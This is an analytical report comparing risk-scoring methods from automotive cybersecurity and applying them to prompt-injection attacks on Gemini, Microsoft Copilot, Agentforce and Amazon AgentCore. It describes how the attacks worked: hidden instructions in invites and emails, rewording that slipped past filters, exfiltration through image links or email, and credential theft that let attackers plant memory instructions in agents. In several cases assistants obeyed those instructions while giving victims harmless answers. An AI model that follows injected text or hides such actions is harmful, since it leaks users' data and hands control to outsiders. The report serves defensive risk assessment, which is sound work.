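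Breier and Hou object that the method doesn't separate inventing an attack from repeating it, which smart card certification does. Cars can stay on the road for well over a decade, giving others time to copy a published attack. They would therefore rate attacks on a car's hardware by the effort needed to repeat them, unless the company has evidence that each car needs fresh work. They would also give a company no credit for its hardware's resistance to an important attack until it had evidence of that resistance.

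Their rule is safer but makes feasibility less useful for setting priorities. They rate all four types of hardware attack they score as highly feasible for someone who copies the attack and has unlimited access to the car. If nearly every attack is easy, the ranking depends almost entirely on impact. Ranking this way may be right for a flaw that an update cannot fix, but the Jeep's owners received a repair, so not every published attack stays easy for the life of the car.

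Another option is to set a target for how difficult an attack should be once the defences are in place. For example, a carmaker could require that an attack on the brakes have a feasibility rating of low or below. A companion specification, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, will cover such targets. HORIBA MIRA (2026), a vehicle engineering company, expected it to be published in the first quarter of 2026, but Breier and Hou still described it as under publication in October.

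### The choice of method can reverse the order

The standard's simplest method rates feasibility only by how close the attacker has to be. Feasibility is high for an attack over a network, medium for one from nearby, low for one that needs local access and very low for one that needs physical contact. All three attacks in the telematics example go over a network, so they all rate high. The brakes then score 5, location history 4 and unlocking 3. This reverses the carmaker's priorities, even though the attacks are no easier or harder than before.

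The remaining method borrows a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws:

**E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U**

V stands for the attacker's distance, C for the attack's complexity, P for the privileges it needs and U for whether a user has to do something. A higher E means an easier attack. Breier and Hou calculate that E cannot exceed 0.91 for an attack needing physical contact, because V is then only 0.20. A score up to 1.05 counts as very low feasibility, so this method also puts every physical attack in the lowest class.

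Both of these methods can badly underrate car theft by CAN injection. They give it very low feasibility because it requires physical contact with the car. If losing the car is a major financial harm, the risk value is then 1, the lowest possible. Under the attack-potential method, a thief with a ready-made device might need less than a day, no expertise and no secret knowledge, which add no points. Moderate access adds 4 points and bespoke equipment adds 7, for a total of 11. That makes feasibility high and the risk value 4, which fits the market for such devices much better.

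### Expert judgement and the attacker's motive

Experts can give different scores even when they use the same method. Lautenbach and colleagues, who based their method on an earlier one called HEAVENS, report that groups of experts using HEAVENS had long discussions about unclear factors and reached inconsistent results, especially for the window of opportunity and financial harm. To reduce the confusion, Lautenbach and colleagues split the window of opportunity into how close an attacker must get and how long the target is exposed.

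*A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (Greiner, Massierer and colleagues, 2022) reports similar trouble in the first months of using the standard at a parts supplier. Breier and Hou summarise the complaint as inconsistent results that often do not reflect reality. Marques and colleagues found a smaller disagreement when they rated the headlamp attack using a public catalogue of attack types, getting a risk value of 3 against the standard's 4. They suggest that their value may be more realistic, but they compared only two scenarios.

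The choice of scoring method may matter less than the scores experts give. Röttgermann and colleagues compared the attack-potential method with HEAVENS for all 256 combinations of four factors. The two agreed in 189 cases (74%) and never differed by more than one level. Some of that agreement results from how the comparison was done, since HEAVENS has no score for time and the researchers used half the sum of the other scores instead. They also warn that different experts will choose different scores, and no scoring method can correct for that.

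*PSP Framework*, a 2023 proposal for another method, argues that the points are fixed weights, which prevent analysts from adapting the model and can produce misleading results. This is only partly fair, because the points are examples and a company may use others. But a company may hesitate to do so, since Röttgermann and colleagues think that departing from the recommended methods needs a good justification.

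Automation could make the scoring more consistent. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes DefenseWeaver, a system that scores attack methods on the same five factors and harm in the same four categories. A program can apply one interpretation to every car, but that interpretation may still be wrong. For example, the distance-based method is already highly consistent, yet it gives car theft by CAN injection the lowest possible risk value.

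UL's *Threat Analyses and Risk Assessment in Practice* points out that the standard also leaves out the attacker's motive. The standard's ratings therefore don't reflect how little criminals have to gain from attacking moving cars. EVITA, an older method, includes motives such as insurance fraud, building a reputation as a hacker, and terrorism. Including motives would make the braking attack less urgent if the likely attacker were a thief and more urgent if it were a hostile state, but carmakers would then have to guess who will attack.

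### Comparing privacy with safety

The standard gives no fixed way to weigh privacy against safety. In its example matrix, a severe loss of privacy gets the same risk value as a fatal crash if the attacks are equally feasible. Because the standard rates the two categories separately, equal values don't mean that the harms are equally bad, but a manager with a single budget still has to compare them.

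HEAVENS makes the comparison explicit by giving safety and financial harm ten times the weight of operational and privacy harm. Each category scores 0, 1, 10 or 100. From the weights that Abouelnaga and Jakobs give for the 2021 version, the overall impact is:

**I = (10 × safety + 10 × financial + operational + privacy) ÷ 2,200**

A result of at least 0.45 is rated severe, at least 0.05 major and at least 0.01 moderate. A crash with the top safety score and no other harm gets 1,000 ÷ 2,200, or about 0.455, which is just enough for severe. The worst possible privacy score, for the abuse of many people's data with extensive media coverage, gives 100 ÷ 2,200 on its own, or about 0.045, which is only moderate. In the telematics example, the risk value for location history would fall from 4 to 3 or lower.

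These weights suit most drivers but not someone hiding from a violent former partner, unless the analyst also counts an assault the data might lead to as a safety harm. The standard permits this because a threat scenario can lead to more than one damage scenario. Rating the assault separately is probably better than raising the weight of all private data, because it would affect only data that could help someone find the victim.

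### Harm to a whole fleet

None of the criteria in Xie and Wang's table takes into account the number of people harmed. Applied strictly, they give the theft of one driver's location history the same impact rating as Volkswagen's exposure of data from 800,000 cars.

EVITA's scale runs from 0 to 4, and attacks with more victims score higher. A fatal crash involving one vehicle scores 3 for safety, and fatal crashes involving several score 4. Tracking one driver scores 3 for privacy, and tracking many scores 4. The Volkswagen exposure therefore scores higher than the theft of one driver's location history, but the scale has no category above "multiple", so the same harm to ten cars or a million gets the same score.

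Breier and Hou consider scale separately from the impact rating. They ask whether breaking into one unit would help an attacker break into others, for instance because every car of a model contains the same secret key. If so, and if the harm could be major or severe, they want the carmaker to test the defence on realistic hardware before relying on it. They treat the window of opportunity as unlimited because an attacker can buy a spare part and study it for as long as necessary. Giving each car its own key reduces the danger for the whole fleet, whether the key protects data or commands.

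### Cars that drive themselves

Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025), in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, argue that existing methods suit conventional cars and neglect what happens when no human is in control. They focus on the two highest levels of automation, where a car drives itself under limited conditions (level 4) or anywhere (level 5). If someone attacks the sensors of a level 4 car, an operator in the car or at a remote centre may be able to stop it safely, but a level 5 car has to do so by itself.

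TARA 2.0 adds the level of automation to the analysis, gives privacy more attention and introduces measures intended to reduce the influence of individual experts. An earlier proposal, TARA+, considered whether the driver could control the car after an attack, which doesn't help in assessing a car without a driver. Benyahya and colleagues demonstrate TARA 2.0 on the processing unit of a level 4 car's driving system. One demonstration can show that analysts can use the method, but not that it produces better priorities.

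Automation would not change the impact rating in the braking example, because death already has the highest safety rating. It would matter more for attacks that a human driver can often correct, such as false directions from the navigation system. Automated cars may also exchange passengers' names, phone numbers and routes, so automation could increase the harm from both data theft and hijacking.

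### What regulators require

ISO/SAE calls the use of its standard "entirely voluntary", but UN Regulation 155 makes risk assessment compulsory in the countries that apply it. To get official approval for a new type of car, a manufacturer needs a certified system for managing cybersecurity and a risk assessment of the vehicle. It must renew the certificate every three years. In 2021, Lautenbach and colleagues expected 54 countries to adopt the regulation into national law within one to three years.

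Following the standard is a natural way to meet these requirements. In a presentation for General Motors, Mackay (2021) noted that the UN's draft guidance matched the regulation's requirements to parts of the standard, and called the standard "a safe attestation option".

The regulation also lists threats and vulnerabilities that manufacturers must consider, including the theft of cryptographic keys, tampering with electronic hardware, and test connections that developers leave open in finished cars. Many of these attacks need physical access, but Breier and Hou argue that a manufacturer cannot dismiss them all for that reason without contradicting the regulation. UL advises companies to check which of the listed vulnerabilities apply to their systems and then look for others.

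The 2025 US rule on connected cars restricts Chinese and Russian technology because of its origin, not because of how an analyst scores a particular attack. The rule cites both data collection and remote manipulation. A supplier working for a hostile state could use its position for either purpose, and could already have the confidential knowledge and long-term access that would add many points to an attack's difficulty score for others. Excluding such a supplier is risk avoidance in the standard's terms, and it removes one source of both dangers, so the government does not have to decide which is worse.

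## The car standard applied to Google's Gemini assistants, 2025

When Nassi and colleagues used the car industry's method to rank 14 attacks on Google's Gemini assistants, data theft came out slightly ahead of control takeover. They rated four attacks critical: stealing a user's email, a worm that steals data as it spreads, streaming video from the user's phone, and opening the windows of the user's home. All four were rated critical only because of the privacy category. Without it, opening windows ranks first and stealing email drops to joint last.

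### What the researchers did

The three researchers, from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach, attacked Gemini's web app, its mobile app and Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. In their scenarios, the attacker knows the victim's email address and sends an email, calendar invitation or shared file containing hidden instructions. The attack begins when the victim asks the assistant a routine question, such as what meetings are coming up.

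A stranger's invitation doesn't always reach the calendar, because Google lets users choose whether to add invitations automatically from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond by email. The researchers assumed that most people keep the default setting, and noted that a stricter one does little against a spouse, boss or former friend, who is probably already a known sender.

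Gemini divides its work among several agents. A main model, the orchestrator, plans each task and calls on separate agents for the calendar, email, home devices and phone. The study sorts its scenarios into five classes:

- **Short-term context poisoning** affects one conversation. The assistant may read out abuse, promote a product or direct the user to a phishing site.
- **Long-term memory poisoning** plants an instruction in the assistant's saved notes, so that it spreads disinformation in later conversations too.
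- **Tool misuse** makes the agent that read the attacker's text do something harmful with its own tools, such as deleting calendar events.
- **Automatic agent invocation** brings in a different agent, such as the one that controls windows, lights and a boiler.
- **Automatic app invocation** opens other apps on an Android phone. The researchers used a web browser to locate the user, download a file and leak meetings and email, and used Zoom to stream video.

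Google had tried to keep a problem in one agent from spreading to others by letting only the orchestrator start agents and by keeping each agent's working text separate. But agents still had to pass their results back to the orchestrator, and those results could include the attacker's text. Text in a calendar entry could therefore cause the assistant to switch on a boiler, much as attackers could reach the Jeep's brakes through its entertainment system.

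The researchers carried out 11 of the 14 scenarios themselves. They argued that phishing and the worm would follow from what they had shown, and for disinformation they relied on an earlier demonstration by Johann Rehberger. The thefts were small. Their server received the titles of six meetings in one test and the subject line of one email in another.

### How they scored harm and likelihood

Nassi and colleagues kept the car standard's four categories of harm but used five levels instead of four: negligible, minor, moderate, severe and critical. A threat's impact is the highest of its four category scores. The top two levels are the most important for the ranking:

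| | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A change to the home that could lead to worse, such as a burglar using an open window | Danger to life, such as a car hijacked while moving |
| Financial | Loss of up to $10,000 | Loss of more than $10,000 |
| Operational | Reversible only with significant effort | Loss of a capability, such as a stolen account |
| Privacy | Theft of important information, such as meetings | Theft of emails or passwords, or live video or audio of the user |

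Safety includes mental health, so an assistant that reads out abuse can score "moderate" without any physical effect.

Likelihood is the mean of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. Five of the factors come from the car standard. Nassi and colleagues added the sixth, which is how much the victim has to do. They scored the attacks as they found them and then again on the assumption that an assistant had a full set of new defences:

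| Factor | As found | With new defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Laptop or phone: 3 | Cluster of graphics processors: 1 |
| Expertise | Computing graduate: 2 | AI expert with a doctorate: 1 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 3 | Unlimited: 3 |
| Knowledge | Victim's email address: 2 | How the defences work: 0 |
| Preparation time | Less than a day: 3 | Several months: 0 |
| User interaction | A routine question: 2 | A routine question: 2 |
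| **Mean** | **15 ÷ 6 = 2.5** | **7 ÷ 6 = 1.17** |
| **Likelihood** | **Very likely** | **Unlikely** |

A mean of 2.4 or more counts as very likely, and a mean from 0.6 up to 1.2 as unlikely. Phishing was the only attack with a different score at the start. It scores 0 on the last factor because it works only if the victim then types in personal details. Its mean is therefore 13 ÷ 6, or 2.17, which counts as "likely".

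A matrix then combines impact and likelihood into a risk level. For a very likely attack, the five levels of impact, in ascending order, give low, medium, high, very high and critical risk.

The car standard would also rate these attacks as easy. An attack that takes a proficient attacker with restricted knowledge and ordinary equipment less than a day scores 6 points, well inside the range for high feasibility. But the two methods rate difficult attacks very differently. If the same attack took six months to prepare, the car standard would add 17 points and lower its feasibility from high to low. In Nassi and colleagues' method, preparation time is one of six equal factors, so the mean would fall only from 2.5 to 2.0, which is still "likely".

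### The ratings

A dash in the table means negligible. The last column is a recalculation that leaves out the privacy score and is not part of the study.

| Threat | Safety | Financial | Operational | Privacy | Risk | Risk without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email theft | – | – | – | Critical | Critical | Low |
| Data-stealing worm | – | – | – | Critical | Critical | Low |
| Video streaming | – | – | Minor | Critical | Critical | Medium |
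| Opening windows | Severe | – | Minor | Critical | Critical | Very high |
| Theft of meeting details | – | – | – | Severe | Very high | Low |
| Phishing | – | Moderate | – | Critical | Very high | High |
| Switching on the boiler | Moderate | Minor | Minor | – | High | High |
| Switching lights | Moderate | Minor | Minor | – | High | High |
| Geolocation | Moderate | – | Minor | Moderate | High | High |
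| Abusive content | Moderate | – | – | – | High | High |
| Spam | Minor | – | – | – | Medium | Medium |
| Deleting or adding events | – | – | Minor | – | Medium | Medium |
| Downloading a file | Moderate | – | Minor | – | Medium | Medium |
| Disinformation | – | – | – | – | Low | Low |

Thirteen of the 14 attacks have the same likelihood rating, so the ranking depends almost entirely on impact. The method has no factor for whether the victim owns the targeted device, although every Gmail user has email to steal and few people have windows that an assistant can open. It also measures how easily someone could attempt an attack but does not measure how often attempts succeed.

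Another weakness is that the method gives the worm the same rating as theft from one person, even though the worm would send itself to the contacts it found in each victim's email and could reach many inboxes. The car standard has the same weakness.

Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. The ratings in their text give 10 of 14, or 71%, probably because their table lists video streaming twice, once for an attack by invitation and once for an attack by email. Counting both entries gives 11 of 15, or 73%.

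Two ratings near the bottom of the table are also inconsistent. Downloading a file has a moderate safety score, so its overall impact should be moderate and its risk high, but the table lists them as minor and medium. The text calls the safety impact of disinformation minor, which would make its risk medium, but the table lists that impact as negligible. With both corrected, 11 of the 14 threats (79%) would be high or above. These errors barely affect the argument, because few would dispute that most of the attacks needed fixing.

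### The order without privacy

Leaving out privacy changes the order much more than those corrections do. Opening windows becomes the greatest risk, rated very high. Phishing, abusive content, geolocation, the boiler and the lights come next, rated high. Email theft, the worm and the theft of meeting details fall to a low rating, below spam.

Even the windows are rated critical only because of privacy. Nassi and colleagues rated the risk of someone photographing the occupant through an open window as critical, and gave the risk of a burglar climbing in the lower rating of severe. The demonstration gives the privacy score some support, though many people would rank burglary higher. Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes lights going out in a Tel Aviv apartment as smart shutters rolled up over four windows. Raising a shutter lets people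 see in, but a burglar would still have to get through the glass.

The ranking without privacy is also hard to defend. It places email theft below spam because Nassi and colleagues rated the theft negligible for money, operation and safety. But an inbox often receives password-reset messages, and a thief who can read them may be able to take over other accounts. A stolen account is a critical operational harm on the study's own scale. Emails can also contain a home address, yet email theft is rated negligible for safety while rough geolocation is rated moderate.

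### Stolen email and danger to life

This method gives stealing someone's email the same severity as hijacking a moving car with the person inside. That is wrong for most users, because almost anyone would rather have their email stolen than risk a fatal crash. HEAVENS reflects that preference by giving safety ten times the weight of privacy.

One argument for the equal rating is that a user can close a window but cannot take back a stolen email, which may contain the address of someone in hiding. But an analyst could score that danger under safety for the people it affects, as with a car's location history. If every stolen email gets the top rating, no higher rating is left for the few that could get someone killed.

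If the worst privacy harm were rated severe, and "critical" were kept for danger to life and other extreme losses, email theft, the worm, video streaming and opening windows would drop to very high, the same rating as the theft of meeting details. Phishing would drop to high. Ten of the 14 threats would still be high or above, so the study's warning that Gemini users faced serious risks holds either way. But the ranking depends on how privacy harm is rated, so it is weak evidence that data theft should come before hijacking.

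### The comparison with the Jeep

Nassi and colleagues hoped to change how the AI industry viewed attacks on its products, as the Jeep attack and the university experiments of 2010 and 2011 had done for connected cars. By their account, many people in the industry assumed that an attacker needed rare skills, costly hardware or access to the model's inner workings, but an attack by calendar invitation required none of these.

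The Gemini attacks also required far less effort than the Jeep attack. Nassi and colleagues estimate that preparation takes less than a day instead of months, and attacking another victim requires only another invitation. The potential attackers are therefore more ordinary people, such as a jealous spouse, a boss, a burglar, a marketer or an obsessive fan.

But none of the 14 Gemini scenarios scored critical for safety, whereas the Jeep attack surely would have. The researchers were more worried about what could happen once companies build language models into self-driving cars and humanoid robots. An instruction hijack in one of these machines could cause the kind of harm that earns their top safety score.

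### Google's response

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare defences. In its June statement for the paper, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks. It also thanked them for helping it "spot and shut down" a new kind of attack.

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), published that same month, describes the defences. Google trained its Gemini 2.5 models on hostile examples to make them harder to trick. Separate classifiers filter malicious instructions out of emails and files, and Google places reminders around outside text to keep the model on the user's task. All of these defences are meant to prevent the instruction hijack itself, so they protect against both data theft and control takeover.

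Other defences limit what a hijacked assistant can do. Gemini removes suspicious links from its answers and does not load images from outside addresses, which makes it harder to send data out. It may ask the user to confirm a risky operation, such as deleting a calendar event, which mainly protects against unwanted actions. It also notifies users when it has blocked an attack. Nassi and colleagues write that these defences were either ineffective or not yet in place when they tested the assistants.

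Google said it had rerun the original attacks and many variations, and had confirmed that the defences worked. Its statement includes no success rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much the defences reduced the risk to users.

### How much the defences might help

Nassi and colleagues estimated the remaining risk themselves, assuming a somewhat different set of defences. They would isolate agents from one another, limit how many the assistant can start at once, and apply fixed rules to what goes in and out. The assistant would also need the user's approval before acting on outside material. It would work out its response with and without the outside text, and consult the user if the two differed.

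With these defences in place, they put six threats at medium risk, four at low and four at very low:

| Remaining risk | Threats |
|---|---|
| Medium | Email theft, worm, video streaming, opening windows, theft of meeting details, phishing |
| Low | Boiler, lights, geolocation, abusive content |
| Very low | Spam, deleting or adding events, downloading a file, disinformation |

The improvement comes entirely from the lower likelihood. An attack that got through would do as much harm as before.

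These ratings are judgements about how hard an attack would become, not measurements of defences in use. A small change could also alter them, because the mean of 1.17 is just below the limit of 1.2. If an attacker needed less than a month instead of several months, preparation time would score 1, the mean would rise to 1.33 and all six medium risks would become high. Breier and Hou warn that an attack on a car that takes months to invent may take minutes to copy, and the same applies here.

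### Later attacks on Gemini

SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) reports that Or Yair, one of the three researchers, got around the new defences and made almost all the earlier outcomes possible again, using message notifications on a phone instead of calendar invitations. Yair reported this to Google on 17 August 2025, less than two months after Google had described its defences as deployed. Google confirmed on 14 November that it had stopped the attacks by improving a classifier. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in the real world.

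Yair could again operate home devices, locate the user and stream video. New outcomes included false entries in Gemini's long-term memory, tasks that repeated every day, and fake messages that seemed to come from people the victim knew. SafeBreach's examples do not include email theft, and Google had by then tightened the limits on which web addresses Gemini would open. In this case, Google's changes may have done more to prevent data theft than hijacking, although a list of examples is weak evidence for that.

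The estimate of remaining risk was based on an attacker needing a cluster of graphics processors and detailed knowledge of the defences. Yair worked out from the outside how the defences behaved, and SafeBreach mentions no special hardware. If equipment and knowledge return to their original scores, and expertise and time stay at their most difficult estimated levels, the six scores are 3, 1, 3, 2, 0 and 2. Their mean is 1.83, or "likely", which would raise video streaming and opening windows from medium to very high risk.

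This recalculation is rough, and Google had not adopted every defence the researchers proposed, so Yair's success does not disprove their estimate. It does suggest that they overestimated what an attacker would need. But Yair had already spent months working on the same assistants, and a newcomer might have taken much longer.

In January 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) described another flaw involving calendar invitations, which the security company Miggo had found and Google had already fixed. According to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, an attacker could send an invitation with instructions in its description and wait for the victim to ask Gemini about their schedule. Gemini would then write a summary of the victim's private meetings into a new calendar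 event that the attacker could read, while giving the victim a harmless answer.

Miggo's attack shows a weakness in rating each action by its usual effect. Nassi and colleagues had treated adding a calendar event as a minor nuisance with no effect on privacy, but in this attack the new event carried stolen data, an outcome they rated very high. Removing suspicious links would not have helped, because the data left through the calendar. Asking the user to confirm the event before Gemini created it might have helped, if the user had read the request carefully.

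Filters that look for suspicious wording would probably have missed the attack too. Miggo said the hidden text looked like a request any user might make and became harmful only when Gemini carried it out with the victim's permissions.

Google does not expect to eliminate indirect prompt injection, which Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google's staff, automated tools and outside researchers look for new attacks, and the company generates variations of each one to retrain its classifiers and models. It then runs simulated attacks with a defence switched on and off to measure its effect. Google can change fixed rules, such as those for confirmations and links, faster than it can retrain a model, so it uses them for urgent repairs. Gavish reports that attacks now succeed less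 often but gives no figures.

Schneier (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, is more pessimistic. Commenting on the Gemini study, he argues that the possible injections are endless and that blocking them as a class would require new basic science. Later attacks fit that view, since Google repaired each flaw and researchers found another. They also fit Gavish's view, because each repair closed a route that had worked, and a criminal would have had to find the next one before Google did.

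The urgency depends partly on whether anyone outside a laboratory is attempting these attacks. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* described indirect prompt injections as "exceedingly rare" in August 2025, although Google's Andy Wen expected the problem to last "for a while". Criminals do know that calendar invitations can deliver attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Quarantined, but still on your calendar*, reported that by October 2026 email security companies were warning of a sharp rise in malicious invitations, though the warning was about invitation attacks in general, not attacks on Gemini.

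## EchoLeak and AgentCorruption: two attacks on workplace AI agents

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant that became public in June 2025, let an outsider steal a company's documents and messages but gave no control over its systems. AgentCorruption, a series of weaknesses in Amazon's platform for running AI agents, became public in October 2026. It also began with theft, but the attacker could steal credentials, which work for anyone who holds them, and use them to take control of other agents.

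### EchoLeak: one email and no click

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the emails, chats and files that the employee has permission to open and adding the most relevant passages to its context. Researchers at Aim Security realised that an outsider could add to this material by sending the employee an email.

The attacker's email contained instructions for Copilot. Microsoft had a filter to catch such emails, but the researchers got past it by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient. When the employee later asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. It then followed the instructions to pick out sensitive information and put it into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser sent the information out when it tried to load the image.

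Two other defences should have prevented this. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, and the page that displayed the answers loaded images only from approved addresses. The researchers found a kind of link that Copilot failed to remove, and an approved Microsoft service that would pass the image request on to them.

The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything. Copilot read the email, and the browser loaded the image automatically. But the victim did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

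An attacker could steal anything in Copilot's context, which might include emails, Teams messages, files from OneDrive and SharePoint, and the employee's earlier conversation with Copilot. The damage therefore depended on whom the attacker emailed, since a finance director can usually open more confidential files than a new recruit.

Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 and gave it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, whose formula for ease of attack the car standard borrows. EchoLeak received the easiest value for all four factors:

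**E = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89**

That is the highest result the formula can give. Microsoft rated the loss of confidentiality high and the loss of integrity low, with no loss of availability. So a flaw can be rated critical almost entirely because of data theft.

Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft took about five months to fix it. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. It said the flaw had not affected any customers. Microsoft runs the service, so it was best placed to check, but it did not publish the evidence. A browser's request for an image looks much like other web traffic, so, as with Volkswagen's location records, the lack of known victims is only weak evidence that nobody took the data.

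### Copilot Studio and Agentforce, April 2026

Companies can build their own agents with Microsoft's Copilot Studio or Salesforce's Agentforce. In April 2026, Capsule Security published an attack on each, called ShareLeak and PipeLeak. In both, an outsider typed instructions into a public web form, such as one for sales enquiries. An agent later read the form as part of its work, looked up customer records and emailed them to the attacker. Microsoft had fixed the Copilot Studio flaw in January and rated its severity 7.5 out of 10.

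EchoLeak sent stolen data out through images, while ShareLeak and PipeLeak used the agent's own email tool. A company can block leaks through images by removing outside addresses from the agent's answers, but that doesn't stop the agent from sending email, and the company may have connected the email tool so that the agent could reply to customers. These attacks were still data theft, because the attacker learned something and changed nothing else. But the theft depended on the agent's power to act, so a company that restricted outgoing email to prevent unwanted actions would also have protected its data.

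Agentforce had been attacked through sales forms before. In September 2025, Noma Security showed that text in a form could make an agent leak customer records through an image link, and Salesforce restricted the outside addresses that its agents could contact. PipeLeak then got the data out by email. Zenity Labs' *Security Research*, an index of the security company's findings, lists SalesBleed, another attack through the same kind of form that stole data without a click. In a second SalesBleed attack, Zenity's researchers used Agentforce in the chat program Slack to impersonate someone and send anonymous phishing messages. Attackers could therefore use Agentforce to steal data or to act in someone else's name.

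All of these were demonstrations by companies that sell security products or services, so they do not show how often criminals steal data this way. They are better evidence that individual fixes did not solve the problem. Each vendor could block the route that researchers had reported, but its agents still had to read text from strangers and had access to customer records.

### AgentCorruption: from a chat message to a company's other agents

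Companies use Amazon Bedrock AgentCore to run AI agents in the Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud. Each agent runs in its own small virtual machine, separate from the others. To use anything outside that machine, such as stored files, the agent presents temporary credentials. These identify its role, which is the set of operations it is allowed to perform.

Zenity's researchers published their attack on 8 October 2026. In *AgentCorruption*, Cornelißen (2026) explains that they built a simple agent that could make web requests, then asked it in the chat to fetch its own credentials and send them to a server they controlled, which it did. The attack also worked on an agent that could run commands instead of making web requests. Zenity argued that the failure was "at the platform level, not the tool level", because any tool that could send traffic out could reach the credentials.

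This was a direct prompt injection, so the attacker needed only a public agent. The victims were the company running the agent and everyone else who used its agents.

The stolen credentials also worked outside Amazon's platform, so the researchers could use them from their own computer. The separate virtual machines no longer helped, because the attacker was not trying to break from one machine into another. How far the attacker could get depended on the role, and the default role covered all the AgentCore agents in the same account and region. Cornelißen lists what the researchers did with it, which comes to this:

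| What the default role made possible | Type of access |
|---|---|
| Finding every agent and memory store in the region | Reading |
| Copying each agent's source code and anything else packaged with it | Reading |
| Reading all users' private conversations | Reading |
| Retrieving keys and login secrets for connected services | Reading |
| Using internal agents that the company never meant to make public | Acting |
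| Changing conversation histories and long-term memories | Acting |

The researchers used the last of these powers to plant entries in other agents' long-term memory. The entries were orders to check an address the attacker controlled before every answer and follow any instructions found there. They would remain in memory after the stolen credentials expired, which would happen within hours. An employee could keep consulting what seemed to be a trusted company agent while an outsider decided how it behaved.

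The attack worked only against a public agent with a tool that could send data out, and it could spread only as far as the agent's role allowed. If a company had replaced the default role with a narrow one, the damage would have stayed with the first agent. The researchers attacked an agent they had built themselves, so their work shows what the platform allowed but not how many companies were exposed.

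### An earlier warning from Unit 42

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had already reported a similar problem to AWS on 17 November 2025. Unit 42 examined the starter toolkit, a program that sets up an agent on AgentCore and automatically creates a role for it. The role gave each agent such broad access to the others that Unit 42 called it "Agent God Mode".

Unit 42 assumed that an attacker had already compromised one agent, a step Zenity later demonstrated. It showed another way for theft to lead to control. An agent with the default role could read or alter another agent's memory only if it knew the memory's identifier. But it could also download the other agent's software package, which contained the identifier. An attacker could therefore steal the package, extract the identifier, and copy the conversation history or plant false entries in it.

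In practice, the identifier was the last thing protecting the memory, even though it was not a password. It worked much like the vehicle identification numbers that some carmakers' apps accepted as proof of ownership. A system that relies on keeping an identifier secret can lose control of its agents through a leak that looks harmless.

The same role also let one agent call other agents, and call code-running tools that had their own permissions. An attacker could start with an agent that had no access to anything sensitive and use it to give orders to one that did. Unit 42 says the danger extended across a customer's whole AWS account, whereas Zenity's attack covered one region of an account.

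### Amazon's reply

AWS does not consider AgentCorruption a vulnerability. According to Cornelißen, a spokesperson told two news sites that the research described "expected and documented behavior".

The documentation partly supports AWS. After Unit 42's report, AWS added a warning that the toolkit's default roles were for development and testing. It told Unit 42 that these roles did not follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". Customers who followed this advice would have avoided most of the damage. Customers had also chosen to open an agent to the public and give it a tool that could contact any address.

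But AWS's toolkit created the role, and many people keep a default that works. A developer who tests an agent and then opens it to customers has to remember to replace a role that causes no visible trouble. Unit 42 concluded that the toolkit's design favored ease of setup over least privilege. AWS may be right that its software worked as designed, but the design still exposed customers.

AWS also changed the behaviour it was defending. Zenity reported the access to credentials on 25 December 2025 and the broad role on 12 January 2026. In February, AWS moved AgentCore to a stricter version of the service that hands out credentials, which made the first step harder. In April it closed Zenity's first report as "informative", and on 22 June Zenity found the role's permissions unchanged. When Zenity checked again on 29 September, the role could no longer call other agents, read private conversations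 or retrieve secrets from AWS's main secrets store. Fiat Chrysler had similarly recalled the Jeeps without conceding a defect.

These changes may not protect every existing agent. The February change applied to newly deployed agents, so roles the toolkit had already created may have kept their old permissions until customers replaced them.

In September, Mascellino reported in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (2026) that flaws in AgentCore's software for developers could also let attackers run commands in sandboxes, the closed environments where agents run code, and reach AWS credentials from there. In December, AWS previewed separate identities for individual agents, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026). A separate identity would help contain an attack on one agent only if AWS or the customer also gave that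 identity narrow permissions.

### Credentials: stolen data that gives control

A credential is information that a system accepts as proof of authority, such as a password, an access key or the temporary credentials of an AgentCore agent, so stealing one is data theft. The consequences depend on what the credential permits. The keys that Volkswagen's software company left exposed led only to more data, as far as anyone knows, while the logins at Subaru and Kia gave access to both data and door locks. AgentCorruption resembles the Subaru and Kia cases because one set of credentials let the researchers both read and rewrite conversations.

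A ranking that treats credentials like other data can therefore be badly wrong. Temporary cloud credentials are strings of characters that reveal nothing about anyone. If an analyst using the car standard considered only their disclosure, the privacy harm would be negligible and the risk value would be 1, the lowest possible, however easy the attack. If the analyst followed the attack to the private conversations and the control of other agents, the harm could be severe, which with high feasibility would give a risk value of 5. The standard allows for these later harms, but the analyst has to follow the attack path far enough to find them.

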